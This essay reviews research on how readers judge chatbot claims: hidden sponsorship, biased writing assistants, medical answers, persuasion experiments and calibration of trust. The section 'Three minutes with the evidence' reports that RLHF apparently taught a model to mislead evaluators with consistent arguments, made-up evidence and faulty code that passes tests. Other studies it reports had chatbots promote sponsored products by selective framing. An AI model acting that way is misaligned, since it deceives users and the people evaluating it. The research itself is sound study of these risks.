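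This seems to contradict the policy experiment, since both warnings disclosed an intention to persuade. Salvi and colleagues favour the explanation that the label identified the product but didn't help people see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. The policy card came closer to doing this because it quoted the chatbot's instructions. When the researchers explained everything at the end, the share of people who preferred keeping their book to taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups where the chatbot had persuaded them. It fell as much among those who had seen the warning and labels, so they apparently learned something new from the full explanation.

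Another explanation is that participants had little reason to resist. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random from lists of popular titles, so the sponsored books were about as good as the others. A reader who took one lost very little, even if she knew somebody had paid for the recommendation. A patient whose chatbot promotes an unnecessary antibiotic has more to lose, but nobody knows whether that would make her pay more attention to a label.

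The chatbots' methods would be hard to catch by checking facts, because the chatbots rarely made outright false claims. They described sponsored books at length and with enthusiasm, and gave the alternatives short, flat descriptions or added caveats. The more a chatbot played down the alternatives, the more likely people were to choose a sponsored book, although this is only a correlation. An online shop's chatbot could do the same using only true sentences, by describing the shop's own cold remedy warmly and dwelling on the side effects of a cheaper one.

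### Writing assistants with opinions

Some machines influence people without addressing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to suggest text arguing for one side. The assistant's opinion influenced both what people wrote, as judged by 500 independent readers, and what they said about social media in a survey afterwards.

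*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The news site Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed people's views more than ready-written arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change.

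The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they think. Persuasion knowledge helps little here, because nobody seems to be trying to persuade them. A person who accepts the end of a sentence from an assistant may remember the whole sentence as her own. Flattery similarly supports something the user already thinks. Warnings may therefore work better when the reader can tell the opinion in the machine's text from her own, as in the policy experiment, though nobody has tested this directly.

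### Whose motives they are

In each of these experiments, someone other than the language model had a motive. A developer such as OpenAI trains the model and wants people to keep using it. An operator, such as a shop or a campaign, puts the model on its website and writes the model's instructions. An advertiser may pay the operator to have the model recommend its products. Any of them can influence an answer, but the reader usually sees only the chatbot.

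People do hold the operator responsible when they know about it. In the policy experiment, those who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They also felt a little colder towards the chatbot, but hardly angrier. The plain AI label had none of these effects. A campaign that wants to be persuasive therefore has an incentive to disclose only that it uses AI, which is all that the EU's rule on chatbots requires. (A separate EU law makes political advertisers name their sponsors, but it does not cover chatbots.)

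Companies also have a reason to make their assistants seem neutral. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people rely less on an assistant when it appears to have values. Together with the findings of Garvey and colleagues, this suggests that a company could use a humanlike assistant to announce a discount and a plain one to announce a price rise.

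Disclosure of intent depends on the operator telling the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Even an honest disclosure would miss effects that nobody intended. A developer who trains a model on people's preferences to make it helpful may also make it flatter them, and a model can pick up a political slant by accident. *IssueBench* (2025) measures this kind of slant with about 2.5 million prompts, which combine 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates based on real requests for writing help. Readers would learn more about an unintended slant from a measurement than from a statement of the company's intentions.

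### Whether a machine can testify

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to trust a chatbot the way people trust a speaker. Much of what people know comes from testimony, which is roughly what somebody tells them. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three common reasons for denying that machines can give testimony.

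- A testifier must intend to tell somebody something, and machines have no intentions.
- A testifier must be answerable for what she says. If a computer gives false information, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg points out, we blame the programmer or the way someone used the program.
- A testifier must be someone we can trust. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed and not merely disappointed, and a machine can't betray anyone. We can only rely on it, as we rely on a bridge.

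Freiman accepts all three differences between people and machines, but argues that we still need a name for what happens when someone learns a fact from a chatbot. A thermometer's user has to interpret its reading, whereas people understand a chatbot's sentences as they would a person's. He therefore proposes the concept of "AI-testimony". Someone gains knowledge this way when an AI system generates a true claim and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and she experiences it much as she would a human's statement.

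He finds some support in existing theories. Jennifer Lackey, for example, allows that a diary can be testimony even if its author never meant anyone to read it, so testimony doesn't always require an intention to inform a reader. But Lackey also holds that testimony comes from persons, who have desires and goals. A diarist is a person, so her example doesn't show that testimony can do without an author.

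In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that new concepts like Freiman's do little to answer the important questions, such as when we should rely on a chatbot. Bell suggests reasoning about chatbots as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. A scientist can use a model this way as long as it resembles the real thing in the respects that matter for the question.

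Chatbots have little in common with human writers when it comes to motives. A reader who asks what a chatbot stands to gain from its answer about antibiotics will conclude that it gains nothing, and feel reassured. She would do better to ask who shaped the answer, as she might ask who wrote the script an employee was reading from.

Freiman also traces responsibility back to people, but acknowledges that it may be hard to say which ones, because so many contribute to a chatbot's answer. This is a practical difficulty as well as a philosophical one. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but thinks that a passenger who finds out that a machine is speaking still has good reason to believe it. That seems right, partly because the passenger knows that the railway is responsible for the announcement and has no reason to lie about platforms. However,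 the user of a shop's chatbot knows less about who is responsible for the answer and may have more reason to worry.

### Whether reliance is enough

If Baier is right, people should ask only whether chatbots are reliable, as they would with a thermometer, and not whether to trust them. It would then be reasonable to rely on a chatbot for the kinds of questions it has a good record of answering, whether or not it has intentions.

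*Caveat Usor*, a short philosophical paper, argues that some kinds of trust require a person, but that people can trust a machine in the sense of no longer questioning whether it is doing its job. The paper says they should combine this trust with vigilance, which it defines as a readiness to start questioning again when signs of unreliability appear. It considers actively looking for such signs incompatible with trust.

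The experiments on hidden sponsors are a problem for this advice, because most people noticed no signs, and people who rely on signs might not become vigilant without them. When the chatbot promoted books subtly, only 15% of participants reported any bias, but the promotion still had a considerable effect on what they chose.

Relying on a chatbot's record has a similar weakness. Suppose that the shop's chatbot is right 98% of the time on subjects where the shop has nothing to sell, but only 60% of the time when it does. If one question in twenty concerns something the shop sells, the overall record is

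$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.961$$

Suppose a customer checks many of a chatbot's answers and finds about 96% of them correct. She may reasonably rely on it, including when she asks whether antibiotics would help her cold. But the chatbot's operator can change its instructions overnight, for a single product, without telling anyone. A thermometer rarely has this problem, because nobody profits from making it read too high for people with a cold. So even a reader who treats a chatbot as an instrument needs to know who controls it and what they gain from its answer to her particular question.

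## Whether checking the content protects the reader

A reader who can't find out who controls a chatbot can still ignore the author and weigh the claims, which Sperber and colleagues call vigilance towards content. Someone who remembers that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't work on viruses can reject the technical answer about antibiotics in seconds, whether it comes from the doctor, the shop or the chatbot.

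Someone who doesn't know this has to look it up, which takes a few minutes and some idea of what to look for. Starting with "reducing pathogen load" wouldn't help much, because antibiotics do reduce the load of some pathogens. This answer is only two sentences long, but a chatbot that argues for something over several minutes can make dozens of claims, and few people have time to check them all.

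### Medical answers and readers without medical training

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how lay readers judge medical answers when they don't know who wrote them. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Based on accuracy ratings from four physicians, 56% of the model's answers went into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group. Each of 96 participants then read ten questions, with one answer per question. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 from the high-accuracy AI group and 30 from the low-accuracy AI group.

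| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Readers accepted 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones, so they showed very little ability to tell them apart. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI answers as the doctors' answers.

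An answer could enter the low-accuracy group if most of the physicians had only said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. Some of these answers were therefore doubtful rather than false, which makes the result less alarming. The doctors' answers were also an imperfect standard for comparison. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source of each answer, found the doctors' answers and the AI answers about equally accurate. Some of the doctors had typed in a hurry, which may be why readers understood their answers less well.

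GPT-3 is long out of date, and current chatbots make fewer medical errors. But the study is about how readers respond to wrong answers, and a newer model's wrong answers are unlikely to be worse written.

### Three minutes with the evidence

People may do better if they can see the relevant evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators a passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of the answers. Most of the evaluators were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute could read about a fifth of one in that time.

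The researchers compared a model before and after RLHF, the training on human preferences. The training barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers. The share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. They accepted 30% of the model's wrong programs before RLHF and 48% after it.

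The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes with both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the original model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, while the trained model's arguments were consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, but often passed every test the students wrote.

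Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) give reasons to doubt Wen and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary training for approval can teach a model to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the model received only the beginning of each passage during training. In more than 85% of cases, that was too little to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

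Chandna and colleagues reran the training for one of the three set-ups, with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they still think the danger is plausible.

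Their criticism is about how the model learned to mislead, not how people responded to it. Evaluators who could consult the passage still accepted most of the wrong answers once a model had learned to argue for them well. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what normal training does to a model, but better evidence that a few minutes of checking can fail to catch wrong answers.

### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

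People have even less chance to check when a chatbot keeps adding new claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

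The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and earned more if they were more persuasive. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In the next experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters, who practised against the AI and could see what it would have said in their place. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI tied with them (difference 0.0, interval −1.7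 to 1.6).

The restriction reduced checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. In a conversation of the median length, 14 minutes, 37 claims works out to one roughly every 23 seconds, including the time people spend typing replies. Almost nobody could look them up at that rate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, rapid messages may also have left people less opportunity to think of objections.

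Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders. This is only a correlation, and the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. People's ratings of their partners suggest that the information mattered, because the restriction lowered their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but their sense of being understood by only about 7.

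Prior knowledge helped people a little. The AI's lead over humans was about 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

The AI also had more influence on what people did. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15p more than those who had talked to professional canvassers. But most of the effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who returned five to ten months later.

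### What dense information does to accuracy

In an earlier project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) proposed that AI could surpass "even elite human persuaders" because it can produce large amounts of information almost at once. They didn't test this, since all their persuaders were language models. But their three experiments covered 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults, which let them study in detail what makes a model persuasive.

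The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to people's moral values or to provide facts and evidence. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

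The researchers then had a language model with web access check 466,769 of the claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the instruction to provide facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62% with this instruction and 78% with other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

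Training for persuasion had mixed effects. In one method, a reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In another, models learned to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds. They became 4.9 percentage points more accurate, but no more persuasive. These results support a milder version of Wen and colleagues' worry that optimising a model for its effect on people can reduce accuracy. Some loss of accuracy is possible but not inevitable, and here the developers deliberately trained for persuasion.

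Readers have many more errors to find when a conversation contains more claims and a larger share of them are inaccurate. In the average condition, a conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one inaccurate claim. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, a conversation contained 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or between six and seven.

Suppose that a reader has time to check three claims, chosen at random, out of 22 of which seven are false. The chance that she finds at least one error is

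$$1 - \frac{15}{22}\times\frac{14}{21}\times\frac{13}{20} \approx 0.70$$

On average, though, she will find only one error and miss six. The check therefore protects her only if finding that error makes her doubt everything else the chatbot told her, much as people lost faith in a confident witness who turned out to be wrong about a detail.

People seldom seem to notice the errors. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

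### Conspiracy theories with and without the facts

If a chatbot persuades people through the facts it offers, it should lose much of its influence without them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts*, using the same method as Boissin and colleagues, in which a language model tries to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. In two experiments, with 1,290 and 903 Americans, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

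| Condition | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the model to inform people rather than persuade them | 11.6 |
| Concise | Told the model to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Overt | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
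| No Facts | Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Baseline | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Single Message | Replaced the conversation with one message tailored to the person | 11.8 |
| Control | Had the model discuss an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Two more conditions in the first experiment changed only how the researchers measured belief, and neither made a detectable difference.

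No Facts was the only version of the treatment that clearly did worse than the baseline. It did an estimated 7.2 points worse after adjusting for initial belief, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 2.8 to 11.4. The model's replies still described the theory as false, but they used analogies, stories and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Because the instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning together, the experiment can't show which of them people needed.

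A notice telling people about the AI's aim made little difference, whereas the card in the policy experiment halved persuasion. The two results may not conflict. The notice reduced persuasion by an estimated 1.8 points, but the interval extends to 6.1, so a halving is unlikely but just possible. The notice was also milder than the card, which quoted the chatbot's instructions.

The result of the Concise condition fits poorly with the idea that more claims are always more persuasive. The replies were about half as long and contained about a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2), yet people's belief fell at least as far. If each claim added 0.3 points of persuasion, as in the political experiments, the shorter replies should have been about 2.6 points less persuasive. That is just outside the interval for this condition, which runs from 1.5 points less persuasive to 6.9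 points more. Perhaps a conspiracy theorist needs answers to a few particular points, and further claims add little.

### Evidence or the appearance of evidence

Costello and colleagues take their results to mean that people respond sensibly to evidence. A believer gives a reason for her theory, the model answers it with facts she hadn't considered, and she partly changes her mind.

A less flattering explanation is that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence. They see many specific claims, with numbers and names, and conclude that the case must be strong. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one of three possible reasons why persuasion rises with the number of claims. The other two are that each claim persuades a little, and that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that suits the listener.

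If people respond to evidence, false claims should persuade them less than true ones whenever they know enough to notice a conflict or have time to look for one, and weak claims should add little. If they respond to the number of claims, false claims that look factual should persuade them as much as true ones, and ten weak claims may persuade them more than three good ones.

But even a sensible reader can't discount a false claim if she has no way of telling that it's false. If about 80% of a chatbot's claims are accurate, she has good reason to give some weight to each of them, including the false ones. Both readings therefore predict that false claims will persuade people who know nothing about the subject. Their predictions differ only for people who could find out whether the claims are true.

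In the debater experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned something. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. These results are hard to interpret because they would be expected if people respond to the number of claims, but also if most people couldn't tell which claims were false.

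Hackenburg and colleagues tried a more direct test in 2025 by telling one model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than when told to use facts (the estimate was 0.7 points lower, which could be chance). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show much about how people respond to falsehoods.

The conspiracy experiments support the first reading better, since appeals to empathy achieved little and short answers worked as well as long ones. But the model was arguing against conspiracy theories, so its facts mostly supported true conclusions. The researchers did not test whether equally specific false claims would have worked as well. The method can also mislead people, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

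Other research is mixed. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations made people find them more satisfying, as we would expect if people respond to the appearance of evidence. But the students who discussed reasoning questions with an AI advisor resisted its false answers more than its true ones when they had felt confident about the question.

The two readings may also be closer than they seem, because the number of facts supporting a position can itself be evidence for it. A human advocate will probably find more plausible facts for a true position than for a false one, so it makes sense to be swayed by a long list. If a language model can find or invent such a list for almost any position, the list becomes weak evidence, as polished prose does.

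Researchers could separate these readings by having a model argue for true and false positions with equally long lists of claims, and giving only some people the time and background knowledge to check them. The people who can check should start to favour the true positions if they respond to evidence, but the extra help should make little difference if they respond to the number of claims.

Checking each claim may still not be enough, because a chatbot can defend a false conclusion with true statements. It could tell the person with the cold that antibiotics kill bacteria, that bacteria live in the nose and throat, that some sore throats are bacterial and that doctors have prescribed antibiotics for decades. She could look up all four claims and find them correct. To reject the conclusion that antibiotics would treat her cold, she would also have to notice that none of the claims is about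 viruses, which cause colds.

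## Whether readers learn from experience how far to trust a machine

Someone who can't judge a chatbot's claims may still find out later whether its advice was good, and trust it more or less the next time. People come to trust or distrust human advisers in much the same way. If they never learn how the advice turned out, they have no reason to change their opinion of the adviser.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a chatbot is a good one, which gets 90% of answers right, and a 10% chance that it is a poor one, which gets only 50% right. The odds that it is good start at 9 to 1. Each correct answer multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each error by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. After *c* correct answers and *w* wrong ones,

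$$\text{odds that the chatbot is good} = 9 \times 1.8^{c} \times 0.2^{w}$$

If a reader starts out 90% confident in a chatbot, four correct answers raise her confidence to 99%. One error instead lowers it to 64%, and four errors lower it to about 1%. Because she starts out trusting the chatbot, her confidence can fall much further than it can rise. But if she mistakes all four errors for correct answers, her confidence rises to 99% even though the chatbot was wrong every time.

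Early research on machine advisers reached conflicting conclusions. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they would have done better to keep using it. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. In most of this work the machine gave a number, a choice between two options or a fixed explanation, and couldn't respond to objections as a chatbot can.

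### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on advisers that do argue back. In the one described at the start, nobody told students which answers were correct, and an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them as often as one that had always been right. The other three tested what happens when people learn the outcome.

Half of the 30 questions were about physics, and the rest were about probability, logic and general knowledge. In one, participants had to say whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five or day nine. (The answer is day nine.) Students got slightly under half of the questions right, so they would have done about as well by guessing.

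Each of the five conversations lasted up to five minutes. In the first four, the adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, and in the fifth it always disagreed. In the versions with feedback, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The instructions warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question, depending on its record on the first four.

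| Participants and adviser | Feedback | Confidence beforehand | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, chatbot | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 students, chatbot | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students, chatbot | Yes | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| 97 students, chatbot | No | High | 38% | – | 48% |
| 140 online adults, chatbot | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | – |
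| 123 online adults, human | Yes | High | 51% | 45% | – |

The third and fourth rows test feedback best because they come from a single experiment in which researchers randomly assigned students to feedback or no feedback. The fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

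Feedback made students much warier of a bad adviser, but some still followed it. An unsure student might change her answer anyway, and Jones and colleagues estimate how often this would happen from her initial confidence. For unsure students in the first experiment, the estimate was about 40%, but 61% adopted the answer of an adviser they had just seen get four questions wrong, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. For confident students, the estimate was about 3%, and 21% adopted the adviser's answer. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was close (p = 0.067) and the group was small, so the adviser probably still had some influence.

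Readers who learn from experience to trust a reliable chatbot also become more exposed to its occasional errors. The students reasonably trusted the adviser with a perfect record, but it persuaded two-thirds of them to give up a correct answer they had been sure of.

### Noticing an error without losing trust

Earlier studies had suggested that people could judge an adviser without any feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had people estimate the dates of historical events with an adviser's help. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know much history, whereas an answer of 1778 is close enough to suggest some knowledge. When a question has only two possible answers, the wrong one is seldom so obviously absurd, and a chatbot can make it sound sensible.

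In the third experiment, students without feedback were somewhat able to tell the chatbot's true answers from its false ones. When it disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But those who had resisted its false answers were no more suspicious of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

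Even with feedback, students couldn't tell why an adviser had been wrong. Students whose adviser was never right thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The reason matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes may be right about the next question, while one instructed to mislead probably won't be.

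Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message from an "LLM Assistant" that named one answer as correct. These messages were less persuasive than conversations (17% compared with 42%). But students who received feedback followed the messages 25% of the time if earlier ones had always been right, and 6% if they had always been wrong. This suggests that students were simply learning whether a cue was accurate, as they might with a weather forecast, rather than forming a relationship with the chatbot.

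### Chatbots compared with human advisers

In the last experiment, some participants acted as the adviser. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. Among people whose adviser disagreed with them on the first question, the chatbot persuaded them 83% of the time and the human 50%.

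Neither adviser had a record at that point, so people did not have to learn to trust the chatbot. On the fifth question, the chatbot that had always been right succeeded 90% of the time, not significantly higher than the 83% for both chatbot groups combined on the first question. A fairer comparison, which accounted for how often the adviser was arguing for the truth, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers made it only after seeing the data. Trust in the chatbot seems to start high and fall when people see it fail, much as in the worked example.

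The comparison was unfair to the human advisers, though. They were ordinary participants who had often got the same questions wrong, and their messages were about a quarter as long. Even when they had to defend a correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. These errors may be why a good record helped them so little, since feedback confirmed their answers but not their explanations. Or people may expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, and so take a machine's record more seriously. Either way, the experiment compared the chatbot only with strangers, so it doesn't show how chatbots compare with doctors.

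### True claims, flattery and effortful thought

Across the four experiments, chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for the truth (81% compared with 71%). Almost all of this advantage came from people who were already confident. In Jones and colleagues' model, the advantage is about 1 percentage point for someone who is 50% confident and 17 points for someone who is 90% confident, mainly because people who were both sure and right were harder to mislead.

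Language models may argue better for the truth because it is the answer they would usually give if asked, so truth itself may not explain the advantage. The chatbots also abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend the truth. Without those conversations, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained. Confidence is not much of a safeguard, because participants were wrong 45% of the time when they were at least 90% confident in an answer.

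The researchers also looked at what the advisers did in 3,563 conversations. If a chatbot's first message flattered the participant, the odds that it would win the argument were about 2.5 times as high. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign flattery at random. They adjusted for what participants had written first, but a chatbot may flatter people who already seem to be starting to agree. Flattery can't be essential, either, because GPT-5, which they used in the last experiment, was still very persuasive. It flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

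People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were a little harder to persuade. The adviser succeeded about 4 percentage points less often with people who scored one standard deviation higher on the trait.

These results have several limits. The first three experiments used students at one American university. The online adults always received feedback, so the experiments did not test whether adults in general also fail to learn without it. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, the puzzles had only two options, and all five conversations took place in a single session. A patient who has used the same chatbot for a year may have learned things about it that these students had no time to learn, but she has probably had fewer clear signs of when it was wrong.

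### What confidence costs a speaker

People can also learn to discount a speaker's confidence. In experiments by Tenney and colleagues, a confident witness lost more credibility than a hesitant one when both turned out to be wrong. In the version described by The Psychologist, two people testified about a car accident, and the mistake concerned what they had been doing earlier that day. So people were willing to doubt a witness's account of the accident because she had been too sure about something else. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) concludes that listeners judge how well a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy. In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two opposing witnesses and found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom they believed.

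This penalty works best when a speaker is sure of some things and unsure of others, so that listeners can compare. If a chatbot gives every answer in the same assured tone, readers can't tell from the tone which answers to doubt.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a chatbot's answers from its explanations. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

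The researchers used two measures. Calibration error groups the estimates by size, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to how many estimates each group contains:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 50% are right. Her error, the average gap between her confidence and the share of answers that are right, is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18. In the experiment with GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations, the error was about 0.29, mostly because people were too confident.

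The other measure is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but participants' estimates scored about 0.6. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and most of it did not reach participants.

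Participants were more confident in an answer when the explanation was about 100 words long than when it was about 30, and least confident when there was no explanation. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports something similar for people who checked claims with the help of a model's explanations or retrieved passages. Their confidence averaged more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgments were wrong, while people without help were much less confident.

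### Whether expressions of doubt help

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording, so that some explanations began with "I am not sure" and others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording strongly affected how much participants trusted the answers. When the researchers selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This second result was simulated from existing ratings, so a live test might turn out differently.

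Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the exam questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Doubt alone didn't help because an answer that is probably wrong can still be the best guess. If a model's answer has a 40% chance of being right on a question with four options, the other three have an average chance of 20%, so someone who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer.

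Expressions of doubt are probably most useful when people can consult another source. A patient has more options than someone taking a test. If a chatbot tells her it isn't sure whether antibiotics would help her cold, she can ask a pharmacist.

Showing people a model's confidence can also backfire if that confidence is wrong. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), some of the 1,364 participants saw a model's answer along with its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their own confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew from about 6 points to about 15.

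### Whether expertise protects

People who think they know a subject well are not much harder to mislead about it. The students in Jones and colleagues' study were more accurate in fields where they claimed more expertise, but no better at resisting the adviser. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who expected to do well on a topic were not significantly better at judging the model's answers.

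Knowing the particular fact is more useful. The students who were confident in a correct answer were harder to talk out of it, and irrelevant neuroscience did not impress the neuroscientists in the earlier experiments. Knowing that viruses cause colds is a good defence against the false answer about antibiotics, but feeling well informed about health may not be.

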